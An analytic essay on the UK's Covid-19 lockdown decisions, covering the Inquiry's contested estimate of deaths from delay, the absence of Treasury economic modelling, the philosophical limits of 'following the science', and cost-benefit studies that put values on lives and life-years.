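Scientists gave ministers numerical estimates of what would happen without restrictions, but ministers mostly had only verbal descriptions of the harm restrictions would do. Clare Lombardelli, the chief economic adviser at the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, told the Inquiry that her department had no "ready-made tool kit" for a pandemic. The Treasury could estimate particular effects, such as how many parents would be unable to work if schools closed. But it did not estimate how many jobs or how much output would be lost with a lockdown or without one.

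Lombardelli's reason was that a lockdown's cost is the difference between the economy with and without it, and nobody knew how the economy would fare without it. If the virus spread freely, many workers would fall ill and frightened customers would stay at home, so the Treasury thought it could not identify a suitable comparison. Epidemiologists faced much the same difficulty and dealt with it by running scenarios. The Treasury could have run scenarios too, one in which customers stayed away and another in which they didn't.

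Lombardelli also thought it unworkable to combine epidemiology and economics in a single model, though Hallett heard evidence that it was possible. A team at Imperial developed models covering both the health and the economic effects of restrictions, but Ferguson says their work focused largely on countries other than the UK.

The gap mattered in September 2020, when ministers considered the two-week "circuit-breaker" lockdown that SAGE advised. A briefing paper advised the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, to "push back strongly" and described the likely economic effects as "catastrophic" and "severe". It did not analyse what would happen to the economy without a circuit breaker, which was the comparison the Chancellor most needed, since England locked down in November anyway.

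In an October note, Johnson asked what the government really achieved "by smashing up the economy if we have no idea how many times" it would have to do so, and added, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis". His former adviser Dominic Cummings complained that Treasury officials repeatedly resisted policies without offering a serious quantitative alternative. Cummings criticised many people in government harshly, but others better placed to judge the models agreed with him. Ben Warner, a special adviser to the Prime Minister, called the lack of economic modelling "the biggest absence throughout the pandemic", and McLean found "very substantial flaws" in one model that the Treasury did produce.

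Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury already had the necessary skills. Hallett called that confidence misplaced, and the Treasury later conceded that it should have consulted more outside experts. Scotland and Wales set up structures for economic advice, but Hallett found little substantive economic modelling in any of the four nations.

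This gap could help either side of the lockdown debate. In March, precise death tolls probably carried more weight than vague warnings. In September, the Chancellor's briefing could call a circuit breaker catastrophic without anyone having to defend a number, and the government turned down SAGE's proposal.

### Did the UK act too late?

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the response of all four UK governments as often "too little, too late". It concludes that the lockdowns "undoubtedly saved lives" but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. By the time anyone first considered a mandatory lockdown, it was already too late to avoid one, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. In *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, the BMA, the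 British doctors' union, reports the Inquiry's further finding that earlier, lighter restrictions might have made the March lockdown shorter "or not necessary at all".

Newspapers mostly reported one figure from the Inquiry's summary, which said modelling had "established" that a lockdown on or just after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The 48% came from work by Ferguson's team. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock and colleagues fitted a model to England's first two waves. They found that lockdown was by far the most effective measure and estimated that imposing it a week earlier would have roughly halved mortality.

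Exponential growth makes a figure of that size plausible. With an R0 of 2.4 and six and a half days between rounds of infection, infections multiply about 2.6 times in a week, so stopping growth a week sooner would have meant about 60% fewer infections at the moment growth stopped. But this assumes that the epidemic was still growing at that rate during that week.

In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, director general of the UK's statistics watchdog, criticized the Inquiry's summary in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. He wrote that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated how certain the estimate was. He had also checked with Ferguson what the model compared. It had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, whereas the summary described moving only the lockdown. If people had already begun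 to keep apart after 16 March, moving only the lockdown would probably have saved fewer lives than moving both.

In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and said that the main report had used more careful wording. He added that the original paper had not made the comparison clear, and that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model. He is right that a badly worded summary doesn't overturn the finding. But readers of the summary could not have known that its firmly stated number depended on a different comparison from the one the summary described.

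Another simulation study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, also moved both sets of measures a week earlier. It estimated that England would have had about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June 2020 and needed 35 days of full lockdown instead of 69. If this is even roughly right, the government's delay led to both more deaths and a longer loss of liberty, so there was no tradeoff between lives and liberty in that week.

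Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, argued that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. In its reply, the Inquiry accepted much of that complaint as it applied to the summary. The statistician Simon Wood raised a more basic objection in the Spectator. After redoing Imperial's large 2020 modelling study with a colleague, he concluded that infections had probably not been surging right up to the first lockdown. If so, the epidemic was already slowing, and a week's delay caused far fewer deaths than calculations that assume unchecked growth suggest.

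The Inquiry is more tentative about the autumn. In *Lockdown Redux*, Honigsbaum quotes Hallett's view that with a circuit breaker in September the second lockdown "might conceivably have been avoided altogether". Honigsbaum doubts that anyone can know whether Johnson's delay contributed to deaths the following winter.

### Did lockdowns reduce deaths at all?

Some critics think lockdowns hardly reduced deaths, whenever they were imposed. UnHerd (2025), a British opinion website, cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) in which lockdowns cut COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. It also cites a paper in *Health Economics* that did not find lower excess deaths in countries that locked down earlier. On this basis it calls the 48% claim "simply not credible".

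Three economists, Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, wrote the meta-analysis. Critics objected that they counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown and left out studies based on epidemic models. By contrast, the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, concluded in a 2023 review that measures against infection had reduced transmission when governments combined them, but the review did not weigh their social or economic harms.

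The 3% and the 48% measure different things, so they do not contradict each other as directly as UnHerd supposes. The 3% is an average for compulsory measures across many places, while the 48% is about timing in one country whose epidemic was, on the modellers' account, growing very fast. An order could have little effect on average and still have a large effect there. The *Health Economics* result is a better objection, since it concerns timing. But comparisons between countries can make strict rules look useless or even harmful, because governments tended to impose them when they saw a bad outbreak coming.

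Voluntary behaviour complicates all of these estimates. People who read about overflowing hospitals in Italy had reason to stay at home before anyone ordered them to. Ferguson said that his model of March 2020 did not account for such changes (UnHerd, 2023), and Edmunds told the Inquiry that models were "relatively crude tools". They usually assumed that people's behaviour would stay constant unless the government intervened because, as Ferguson explained, nobody understood well enough how it would change. The scenario of 510,000 deaths therefore compares a lockdown with a country in which people carry on as usual during a deadly epidemic.

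Comparisons between countries have the opposite problem. If people also stay at home in a country without a lockdown, a country with one will look little better, and the order will seem to have achieved almost nothing even if staying at home saved many lives. Woolhouse told the Inquiry that he had seen no good analysis showing that the legal requirement to stay at home was the "killer punch" that the UK had needed. His doubt about the legal order is compatible with thinking that people had to reduce their contacts somehow.

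How much people would have changed their behavior on their own is still uncertain, and it probably varied. Someone with savings and a desk job could stay home much more easily than a bus driver. Government action also affected what people did voluntarily, because they took school closures and daily briefings as signs that the danger was serious.

The same uncertainty applies to the economic damage, because a restaurant loses its customers whether the law closes it or fear keeps them away. Estimates of lives saved and of economic damage should therefore make the same assumption about what people would have done without a lockdown. If most people would have stayed at home anyway, the lockdown saved fewer lives and caused less of the damage. An estimate that credits the lockdown with saving hundreds of thousands of lives, by comparing it with a country that carried on as normal, should also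 attribute most of the damage to it.

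## Can facts about a disease show which policy is right?

Even if modellers and economists had agreed in March 2020 on what each measure would do to deaths, schooling, income and ordinary life, ministers would still have had to choose between the measures. Trotter (2021) argues in *COVID-19 and the Authority of Science* that nobody can decide on a lockdown simply by following the science, because "facts alone never yield moral-political conclusions".

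### The argument step by step

1. A conclusion about what a government ought to do follows only from premises that include one about what matters and, where good things conflict, how much each matters.
2. Epidemiology establishes what a disease and the measures against it do. It does not establish how much each effect matters.
3. So no policy conclusion follows from epidemiology alone.
4. Skill in epidemiology is skill in establishing findings of that kind.
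5. So this skill alone does not qualify anyone to say which policy is right.

The first premise goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that writers on morals moved from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The argument "Closing schools will prevent 400 deaths, so we ought to close them" has the same gap. It needs another premise, such as "We ought to do whatever prevents 400 deaths". Few people would accept that premise once it was stated, since it could also justify closing schools for ten years.

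The German sociologist Max Weber applied the point to scientists. In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, he argued that science can show people which means will achieve an end and what side effects those means will have, but not whether the end is worth the side effects.

Philosophers still dispute how sharply facts and values differ. Trotter thinks they are never entirely separate, but he finds the distinction useful, much as doctors find it useful to distinguish high blood pressure from normal. The argument doesn't depend on a strict separation. Even if the right policy were simply the one that produced the most well-being, someone would have to show that this is what makes a policy right, and epidemiologists do not study that question.

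In Trotter's pandemic version, two reasonable people accept the same findings but choose different responses because one values freedom highly and the other puts safety first. He adds that anyone who claims to be following the science is "either confused or dishonest". That is too harsh on politicians who meant only that they used the evidence as a guide, but it fits those who claimed that the evidence alone determined their policy.

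Mills, in the 2021 essay *Unmasking Scientific Expertise*, is more forgiving towards experts. He does not object to their making value judgements, provided they do so openly. His main example is masks. In March 2020 Fauci advised Americans against wearing them, saying that the evidence that they worked was weak. He later explained that officials had also feared that the public would hoard masks that health workers needed. Putting health workers first was probably right, but it was a value judgement, and people who heard only about the evidence could not have known that it had influenced the advice. Mills notes that Japan and China adopted masks without waiting for new studies, and suggests that they weighed the tradeoffs differently.

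The American philosopher David Estlund argues separately that knowing which policy is right does not entitle someone to impose it on everyone else. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and calls the inference from expert to boss a fallacy. Because his objection concerns authority over ends, not what an epidemiologist can know, it would still stand if one of the five steps above failed.

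### Eight weeks without school

Suppose everyone agrees that closing schools for eight weeks would prevent 400 deaths, and that the people saved would live another ten years on average, a gain of 4,000 life-years. They also agree that closure would keep one million pupils out of the classroom, a loss of 8 million pupil-weeks of classroom time, and would have no other effects.

Let *w* be the number of pupil-weeks that a life-year is worth. Closure is right only if the life-years saved are worth more than the schooling lost:

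4,000 × *w* > 8,000,000, so *w* > 2,000

At forty school weeks a year, 2,000 pupil-weeks is a year of school for fifty children. The parents, pensioners and ministers in this example have to decide whether fifty children should miss a year of school so that one person can live a year longer, and they can disagree about that even if they agree about the virus.

If better data show that closure would prevent 800 deaths, the threshold falls to 1,000 pupil-weeks, and someone who values a life-year at 1,500 pupil-weeks should switch from opposing closure to supporting it. If closure would prevent 40,000 deaths, the threshold falls to 20 pupil-weeks, half a school year for one child, and almost everyone would close the schools. Facts can therefore end a dispute in practice when they push the threshold outside the range of values people actually hold, but they can't show anyone which value in that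 range to hold.

Choosing the unit also involves a judgement. Counting life-years ranks a young person's death as worse than an old person's, which Trotter thinks is how most people feel. He compares 40,000 people who each lose 50 years in car crashes with 400,000 who each lose 5 years to an infection. Both groups lose 2 million life-years, so the measure counts the two events as equally bad, although ten times as many people die in the second. Others hold that everyone who wants to go on living loses the same thing when they die, the rest of their life, whatever their age.

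If the 400 people in the school example were young adults with 50 years ahead of them, the threshold would drop from 2,000 to 400 pupil-weeks per life-year saved, but it would stay at 20,000 pupil-weeks per death prevented. An epidemiologist can supply both counts, but choosing between them is a question about fairness between generations.

### Liberty as a limit

In the example so far, schooling is a good that enough saved lives can outweigh. A person can instead treat a good as a constraint, a limit on what a government may do to people even when the benefits are large. Most of us think this way about our organs. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor for organs that would save five dying patients, and nobody tries to work out how many patients would change the answer. Some people think about the freedom to leave home in a similar way.

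| How liberty counts | What the facts have to establish | What changes if a lockdown would prevent twice as many deaths |
|---|---|---|
| As a weight | How many life-years the lockdown saves for each week of confinement | The threshold halves |
| As a constraint with an exception for emergencies | Whether the danger is grave enough and milder measures would fail | Nothing, unless the danger now counts as grave enough |
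| As an absolute constraint | Whether the order confines people whom the government has no right to confine | Nothing |

Someone who treats liberty as a constraint still needs facts, though often different ones. If she thinks the state may confine only people who endanger others, she needs to know how many people are infectious without realising it. If almost anyone could be, she might accept a general lockdown, or demand mass testing so that only infected people have to stay at home.

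Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant defended something like the emergency version in a 2020 paper on the epistemic duties of government leaders. They accept that a lockdown could be right in principle, but argue that a government owes its citizens good evidence before it suspends their basic liberties, and that governments in the spring of 2020 had not met this duty. They put the burden of proof on whoever restricts liberty. Someone who put it on whoever lets a deadly virus spread could read the same studies and reach the opposite conclusion, and more research on the virus would not show who should bear the burden.

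Cameron and colleagues combine the two forms in a proposal for judging rules that restrict only some people, such as the elderly (summarised in Boyd, 2021, *Science, politics, ethics and the pandemic*). They weigh liberty against well-being, for the population and for individuals, and add a test of proportionality to protect equality. If a rule confined only people over seventy, its benefits to well-being might outweigh the loss of liberty, but it might still fail the proportionality test.

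Life can be the constraint as well. Ferguson's team treated hospital capacity this way when they called suppression the only viable strategy.

### "Infinite value"

People can give something a weight without saying so, or even noticing. Francis Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health until 2021 and sat on the White House Coronavirus Task Force, later said his own profession had done this. He was speaking in July 2023 in Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, at a convention of Braver Angels, an American organisation that brings political opponents together to talk. He shared the stage with Wilk Wilkinson, a trucking manager and podcast host who had sharply criticised the pandemic response.

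Reason's *Former NIH Director* (2024), an opinion column, quotes Collins as saying that public health people have a "very narrow view of what the right decision is", namely something that will save a life. "You attach infinite value to stopping the disease and saving a life," he said, and "a zero value" to whether the measure disrupts people's lives, ruins the economy and keeps children out of school. The columnist Pamela Paul quotes the "zero value" remark in nearly the same words.

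In the school example, an infinite value for life makes the threshold irrelevant, because closure would be right whether it took 2,000 pupil-weeks or 2 million to save a life-year. Nobody lives by this rule, which would justify a universal speed limit of 25 miles per hour, as the Reason column points out. Regulators routinely put finite values on reducing the risk of death. The rule also fails when lives are at stake on both sides, for instance if a lockdown prevents infections but causes patients to miss cancer screening.

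It makes more sense to read Collins as describing an omission. He also said that "we weren't really considering the consequences" of measures such as school closures. An official who cares a great deal about schooling but leaves it out of her analysis will recommend the same policy as one who thinks it has no value.

The remark is imperfect evidence about 2020. Collins was looking back after three years and generalising about a profession, before an audience that included angry critics. He defended the overall response while admitting mistakes (Braver Angels, 2024). His words don't show what any particular official thought at a given meeting. But he had little to gain from inventing this failing, and he had been close enough to the decisions to recognise it.

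Cuomo openly stated much the same weight when he said that the goal was to "save lives, period, whatever it costs". He did not apply this literally, since he was soon planning to reopen businesses while people were still dying. But as an elected politician, he had the authority to set such a priority, and New Yorkers who thought it absurd could hold it against him. They could not do that when advisers built a priority into a recommendation without mentioning it.

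### When one option is better on every count

The tradeoff might not exist. Ball compared countries and concluded that there was none between lives and the economy. If suppressing the virus saved more lives and also protected incomes, a government would not need to know how many jobs a life is worth.

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. Dominance does need a premise about values, but only that more of each good is better, and hardly anybody disputes that. Suppose the government in the school example can also act sooner:

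| Option | Life-years saved | Pupil-weeks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep schools open | 0 | 0 |
| Close at once for three weeks | 4,500 | 3 million |
| Close at once for eight weeks | 6,000 | 8 million |
| Close later for eight weeks | 4,000 | 8 million |

Both early closures are better than the late one on at least one outcome and worse on none, so the government can reject the late closure without discussing what a life-year is worth. The simulation of an earlier English lockdown had the same pattern. If the simulation was right, forecasts alone were enough to show that waiting was a mistake.

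Three options remain, and none is better than another on both schooling and life-years. Closing schools for three weeks instead of keeping them open loses 3 million pupil-weeks and saves 4,500 life-years, or about 670 pupil-weeks lost per life-year saved. Extending the closure to eight weeks loses another 5 million pupil-weeks and saves another 1,500 life-years, or about 3,330 pupil-weeks for each. Someone who values a life-year at 500 pupil-weeks should keep schools open, someone who values it at 2,000 should close them for three weeks, and someone who values it at 5,000 should close them for eight.

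Ball's comparison has the same limitation. Even if he is right that suppression was better for both lives and incomes than letting the virus spread, governments still had to decide how to suppress it. (The comparison is only suggestive, since countries differed in other ways too.) In the Imperial scenarios, adding school closures prevented many more deaths but pupils lost schooling, so neither package was better in every respect. National totals also don't show who loses, since a policy can raise both average income and average life expectancy and still ruin a café owner.

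### Goals that public health already has

An epidemiologist could answer that her field has always had a goal, which is to prevent illness and death. Engineers, likewise, are supposed to build bridges that stay up, and nobody expects them to justify that goal before they recommend thicker steel. Weber noticed the same thing about medicine, which rests on the assumption that doctors should preserve life and does not address when life is worth living.

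This answer is enough for much health advice. "Wash your hands" needs little more than evidence that washing prevents infection, because nearly everyone wants to avoid infection and soap is cheap. Trotter allows for such cases in his own scheme for classifying guidelines. He holds that every guideline contains both factual and value claims. Factual claims are secure if good evidence supports them, and value claims are secure if they reflect widely shared values and do not balance them in a way that is likely to be controversial. He thinks most guidelines early in a pandemic are insecure on both counts.

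The claim that preventing deaths is good is secure by that test. But justifying a school closure requires the claim that preventing these deaths is worth 8 million pupil-weeks of schooling, which is not secure. People who share the public health goal of fewer deaths may still disagree about what to give up to prevent each one, so the goal alone doesn't establish that claim. The engineer would face the same problem if thicker steel meant that the town could not afford a school.

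Some people in public health think the field has become too attached to its own goal. Sandro Galea, a dean of public health, argues in his book *Within Reason* that treating health as the ultimate good risks taking away people's choice of what to value. The host of Crooked Media's *Has Public Health Lost Its Way?* gives the example of motorcycle helmets. The host thinks they are obviously worth wearing, but has never felt the rush of riding without one, and says the same is true of the people who made the law for riders who have.

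Compulsion is harder to justify for motorcycle helmets than it was for COVID-19, because a rider without a helmet mostly endangers himself, whereas someone infected at a party may pass on the virus and kill a stranger. That risk to others is a good reason to let governments compel people in an epidemic, but it doesn't determine how long schools should stay closed.

### How sure must a scientist be?

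The second premise assumes that epidemiologists can report what a measure does without making value judgements themselves, which many philosophers of science deny. The premise resembles what they call the value-free ideal, the view that scientists should not use moral or political values to decide whether to accept a hypothesis.

Richard Rudner argued against this view in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

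Mills describes a case from 1976 in which two soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a swine flu that resembled the 1918 virus. Tests suggested that it had spread to more than 200 recruits, and the US government began a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. The campaign ended in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine and the press had reported cases of a serious nerve disorder among them. The virus never spread beyond the base. Critics called the campaign a fiasco based on flimsy evidence. Thirty years later, an article in a public health journal still praised it, arguing that overreaction is the better mistake when lives are at stake. Both sides knew the outcome but disagreed about whether doing too much or too little was the worse error.

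The school example shows how this works in numbers. Suppose there is a probability *p* that closing schools for eight weeks prevents the 400 deaths, and otherwise it prevents none. On average it then saves 4,000 × *p* life-years, and closure is worth it only if

4,000 × *p* × *w* > 8,000,000, so *p* > 2,000 ÷ *w*

Someone who values a life-year at 10,000 pupil-weeks of schooling should close the schools once she is more than 20% sure that closure works, while someone who values it at 2,500 should wait until she is more than 80% sure. A scientist who announces that "closing schools works" as soon as she is 60% sure has chosen a level of proof that suits only some of her listeners.

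The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that a hypothesis has, say, a 60% probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. SAGE's minutes would have been better if they had done this more often. But Rudner had already pointed out that "the probability is 60%" is itself a claim that a scientist has to accept on imperfect evidence. In an epidemic, that probability depends on many earlier choices, such as which data to trust and which assumptions to put in the model. A minister who read the death tolls in Report 9 could not easily have adjusted them for the team's pessimistic assumptions.

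The philosopher of science Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that values may help determine how much evidence is enough, but may not replace evidence. Under this rule, a modeller may warn of a deadly epidemic on weaker evidence than she would want for a harmless one, but she may not treat her wish to close schools as evidence that they spread the virus.

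Officials do not always apply the same standard of proof. Boyd summarises an article by Brusa and Barilan, who saw a paradox in how governments relied on low-quality evidence when they harmed children by keeping them out of school, yet insisted on a very high level of safety data before vaccinating them. There may be an ethical defence of this, since many people think it worse to injure a healthy child with an injection than to let her miss lessons.

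Collins gave a similar defence of acting on weak evidence when he debated a critic on a podcast, Braver Angels' *Episode 9*. When people were dying, he said, officials had to decide with imperfect data and feared that being slow would make things worse. He also called the failure to convey uncertainty his "number one lesson" about how public health officials had communicated. These remarks are consistent, because the fear of delay that can justify acting at 30% confidence doesn't justify letting people believe the figure is 90%.

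So the second premise needs rewording. Epidemiologists must make some value judgements to reach their findings, but the findings don't show that those judgements are right. A forecast based on the assumption that underreaction is the worse error can't be used to prove that assumption. With the premise reworded, the conclusion still follows, and it matters more in practice, because a minister who thinks he is receiving only facts may be adopting someone else's view of which mistakes are worse.

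### Could experts be better judges of value too?

Perhaps epidemiologists should have authority over the values as well, because they are better at thinking about them. Public health specialists spend their careers on decisions about life and death, while a minister may have thought about the subject only briefly and be worried about the next election. The first five steps don't rule this out, because they imply only that skill in epidemiology is not enough by itself, and an epidemiologist might also be wise.

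There is some reason to doubt that expertise about a disease makes someone good at weighing policy tradeoffs. Lavazza and Farina (2020), in *The Role of Experts in the Covid-19 Pandemic*, draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition of an expert as someone who has extensive knowledge in a particular domain and can apply it to new questions in that domain. Knowing how a virus spreads doesn't teach someone to compare a missed year of school with a year of life. Lavazza and Farina also point to the exclusion of disabled people from life-saving treatment in the US, a medical decision that depended on a highly contested view of whose life to save. And if Collins is right about his colleagues, a career spent preventing deaths can make people worse at noticing other losses.

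The people who suffer a loss often understand it best. In Braver Angels' *Episode 8*, Travis Tripodi, the critic who debated Collins, spoke about a cousin who had struggled with addiction and had recently died. During the pandemic the cousin had lost his job, his support system and his community. One family's story can't show that the restrictions caused the death, but Tripodi knew what isolation had meant to his cousin, which an adviser looking at national data would not have known.

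Estlund's objection is meant for cases where an expert really is a better judge of values than the rest of us. He doesn't deny that some people know better, but he argues that political authority needs a justification that no reasonable citizen could reject, and reasonable citizens will disagree about who the wise people are. Similarly, the singer's surgeon may not operate without her consent, even if he is right that she would be happier in ten years if she gave up her voice.

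Experts can still argue about values like anyone else. When a recommendation involves values and will in effect become an obligation, Lavazza and Farina ask experts to defend it with reasons the public can assess, rather than by appeal to their standing. An epidemiologist who says that saving a life-year is worth fifty missed years of school, and explains why, may well persuade people.

Some philosophers reject Estlund's requirement and think that whoever would decide best should decide. They would still need a way to identify that person. Over many forecasts, an epidemiologist builds up a record that anyone can check. By June 2020, for example, anyone could see that Ferguson's forecast of UK deaths had been much too low. But if an adviser says that a life-year is worth 2,000 pupil-weeks, no later count of deaths or exam results will show whether she was right.

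## What happened when people weighed the harms openly?

On 30 March 2020, two weeks after Report 9, two Chicago economists published a dollar estimate of the value of preventing COVID-19 deaths. Others soon compared such estimates with the economic damage of lockdown and reached opposite conclusions. They disagreed about the facts, but the result often depended more on the value they placed on preventing a death.

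### A price per life or a price per year

The value of a statistical life is the amount a society would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2020), in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?*, give the standard example. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, though none of them has put a price on their own life. US government departments use a figure of about $10 million, which economists derive mostly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

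The alternative is to value each year of life gained. Analysts usually divide the value of a statistical life by the years the average person in those studies has left, then multiply the result by the years each prevented death would save. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year.

British officials use both methods. The Department for Transport values preventing a road death at about £2 million. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, was normally willing in 2020 to pay up to £30,000 for a QALY. In December 2025 the government announced that NICE's usual range would rise from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. The Treasury values a QALY at £70,000, in 2020–21 prices, in the 2022 edition of the *Green Book*, the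 government's manual for appraising policies.

Suppose a lockdown prevents 100,000 deaths, and each person saved lives ten more years in good health:

| Value used | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| £2 million a life | 100,000 × £2 million | £200 billion |
| £70,000 a life-year | 100,000 × 10 × £70,000 | £70 billion |
| £30,000 a life-year | 100,000 × 10 × £30,000 | £30 billion |

If the lockdown costs £100 billion, it is well worth the cost when a life is valued at £2 million, but not at either of the other values.

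Most of the gap between £200 billion and £30 billion comes from counting years instead of lives. A person of average age has roughly forty years left, so £2 million a life works out to about £50,000 a year. At that rate, ten years are worth £500,000 and the lockdown is worth £50 billion. Using the NHS's lower price for a year of life removes the other £20 billion.

### An American benefit of $8 trillion

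Greenstone and Nigam (2020), in *Does Social Distancing Matter?*, used the Imperial College simulation to project that three to four months of moderate distancing would save 1.7 million American lives by 1 October, 630,000 of them because intensive care units would not be overwhelmed. They valued the lives saved at about $8 trillion, or $60,000 per household, using a different value of a statistical life for each age group. They did not estimate what distancing would cost, so their figure could not show that it was worthwhile.

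In *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve*, Thunström, Newbold and colleagues (2020) assumed that distancing would reduce contact between people by 38%, save 1.24 million lives and cost $7.2 trillion in lost output. Valuing each life at $10 million, they put the benefits at $12.4 trillion, which was $5.2 trillion more than the cost. They also calculated that the cost would exceed the benefits if the average value of a life saved were below $5.85 million, which was a real possibility because most of the people at risk were old.

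Robinson and colleagues tested that possibility. (Jason Shogren co-wrote both papers.) They used the ages of the 88,243 Americans whose COVID-19 deaths the CDC had counted by 30 May 2020 to value those deaths in three ways. The first method used the same value at every age. The second gave every year of life the same value, so a death at 40 counted for $10.63 million and a death at 85 or over for $2.03 million. The third used a value that rises until middle age and then falls, as it does in some studies of workers' pay. They then applied the average value per death from each method to Thunström and colleagues' 1.24 million lives.

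| Value by age | Average per COVID-19 death | Total benefit | Benefit minus the $7.2 trillion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every age | $10.63 million | $13.2 trillion | +$6.0 trillion |
| Same for every life-year | $4.47 million | $5.5 trillion | −$1.7 trillion |
| Highest in middle age | $8.31 million | $10.3 trillion | +$3.1 trillion |

The assumptions about the virus and the economy are the same in every row. The last row is also less certain than it looks, because the studies of pay covered workers only up to age 62, and Robinson and colleagues assumed that the value stayed level after that. When they used another version of the same research, which did not adjust for differences between generations, the average fell to $4.18 million, and at that figure distancing would have cost more than it was worth.

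Evidence about what older people would pay doesn't show which row is right. Some studies find that the value falls with age, and others that it stays the same or rises. In The Regulatory Review's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* (2020), Robinson calls the appropriate value for people over 65 "very uncertain", though most COVID-19 deaths were in that group.

### A British loss of at least £68 billion

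In *Stay at Home, Protect the National Health Service, Save Lives* (2020), Miles, Stedman and Heald used NICE's figure of £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year and concluded that the UK's first lockdown had cost more than it was worth. Miles is an economist at Imperial College, where Ferguson's team also worked.

A summary on VoxEU, an economics website, began with assumptions that favoured lockdown. It assumed that 500,000 people would have died without lockdown, as Imperial had estimated, and that lockdown had therefore saved 440,000 lives, since about 60,000 people had died. It valued those lives at £132 billion, counting ten quality-adjusted life years for each. It put lost output at 13–14% of annual GDP and attributed two thirds of that to lockdown, since people would have changed their behaviour anyway. Lockdown's share of the loss was about £200 billion, or £68 billion more than the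 benefit.

Their less generous assumptions made lockdown look much worse. They thought a loss of five QALYs per death more plausible than ten, because many of the people who died had already been ill. Their lowest estimate of lives saved was 20,000, a figure they admitted was rather arbitrary. They did not include in the £200 billion any lasting damage to education or to patients who missed treatment, although referrals for suspected cancer had fallen by 70% in April.

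Miles, Stedman and Heald defended the £30,000 limit mainly on grounds of consistency. The NHS applies it to treatments for cancer and heart disease, and they saw no reason to treat a year of life differently because a virus threatened it. In *Living with COVID-19* (2020), they called for people to "normalise" how they viewed the disease. They pointed out that if a year of life were worth £750,000, as one group of British researchers had suggested, the NHS ought to be spending vastly more than it does.

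The argument is stronger against using £750,000 than for using £30,000. NICE's limit reflects what the health service will pay from its budget, which may be too small. The Treasury values a QALY at £70,000, more than twice as much. Under the assumptions that favour lockdown, its benefits exceed its costs if a QALY is worth more than about £45,000 (£200 billion divided by 4.4 million QALYs). The authors said that lockdown would still be too expensive in nearly all their scenarios even if the NHS value were tripled, but this scenario is an exception.

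The factual assumptions matter just as much in the British case. If a life is valued at £2 million, a £200 billion lockdown is worthwhile if it prevents more than 100,000 deaths. An estimate of 440,000 deaths prevented is well above that threshold, and an estimate of 20,000 is well below it.

In *Counting the costs of COVID-19*, Kent (2020) criticised the British calculation for leaving out the value of future treatments. Someone who avoids infection in April may catch the virus in December, when doctors know better how to treat it. The value of the delay depends on how quickly treatments improve, which nobody knew in summer 2020.

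### Where the studies differed most

Iwamoto's *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* (2021) converted six studies of restrictions in 2020 into comparable terms. The six were the papers by Thunström and colleagues and by Miles and colleagues, American studies by Doti, Scherbina, and Broughel and Kotrous, and a British study by Rowthorn and Maciejowski. A policy is justified by this measure if preventing a death is worth more than it costs. The figure for Miles and colleagues uses their lowest estimate of the cost and highest estimate of lives saved.

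| Study | Cost of preventing one death | Value of preventing it | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broughel and Kotrous, US | $228,000 | $338,000 | Yes |
| Scherbina, US | $726,000 | $5.6 million | Yes |
| Doti, US | $1.1 million | $4.2 million | Yes |
| Thunström and colleagues, US | $5.8 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Rowthorn and Maciejowski, UK | £187,000 | £2 million | Yes |
| Miles and colleagues, UK | £454,000 | £300,000 | No |

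Apart from Thunström and colleagues, who counted output lost in later years, the studies differ much more in the value they place on a life than in their cost estimates. If Miles and colleagues had valued each life at £2 million, as Rowthorn and Maciejowski did, the benefits would have far exceeded the costs in the scenario most favourable to lockdown.

Iwamoto thinks the values in such studies are probably too high, so five passes out of six are not strong evidence that lockdowns were worthwhile. Most of the values come from research on people of working age facing very small risks, and people who died of COVID-19 had fewer years left. Someone saved by one lockdown might also have needed another to survive the next wave, so not all the years that followed should count as a benefit of the first.

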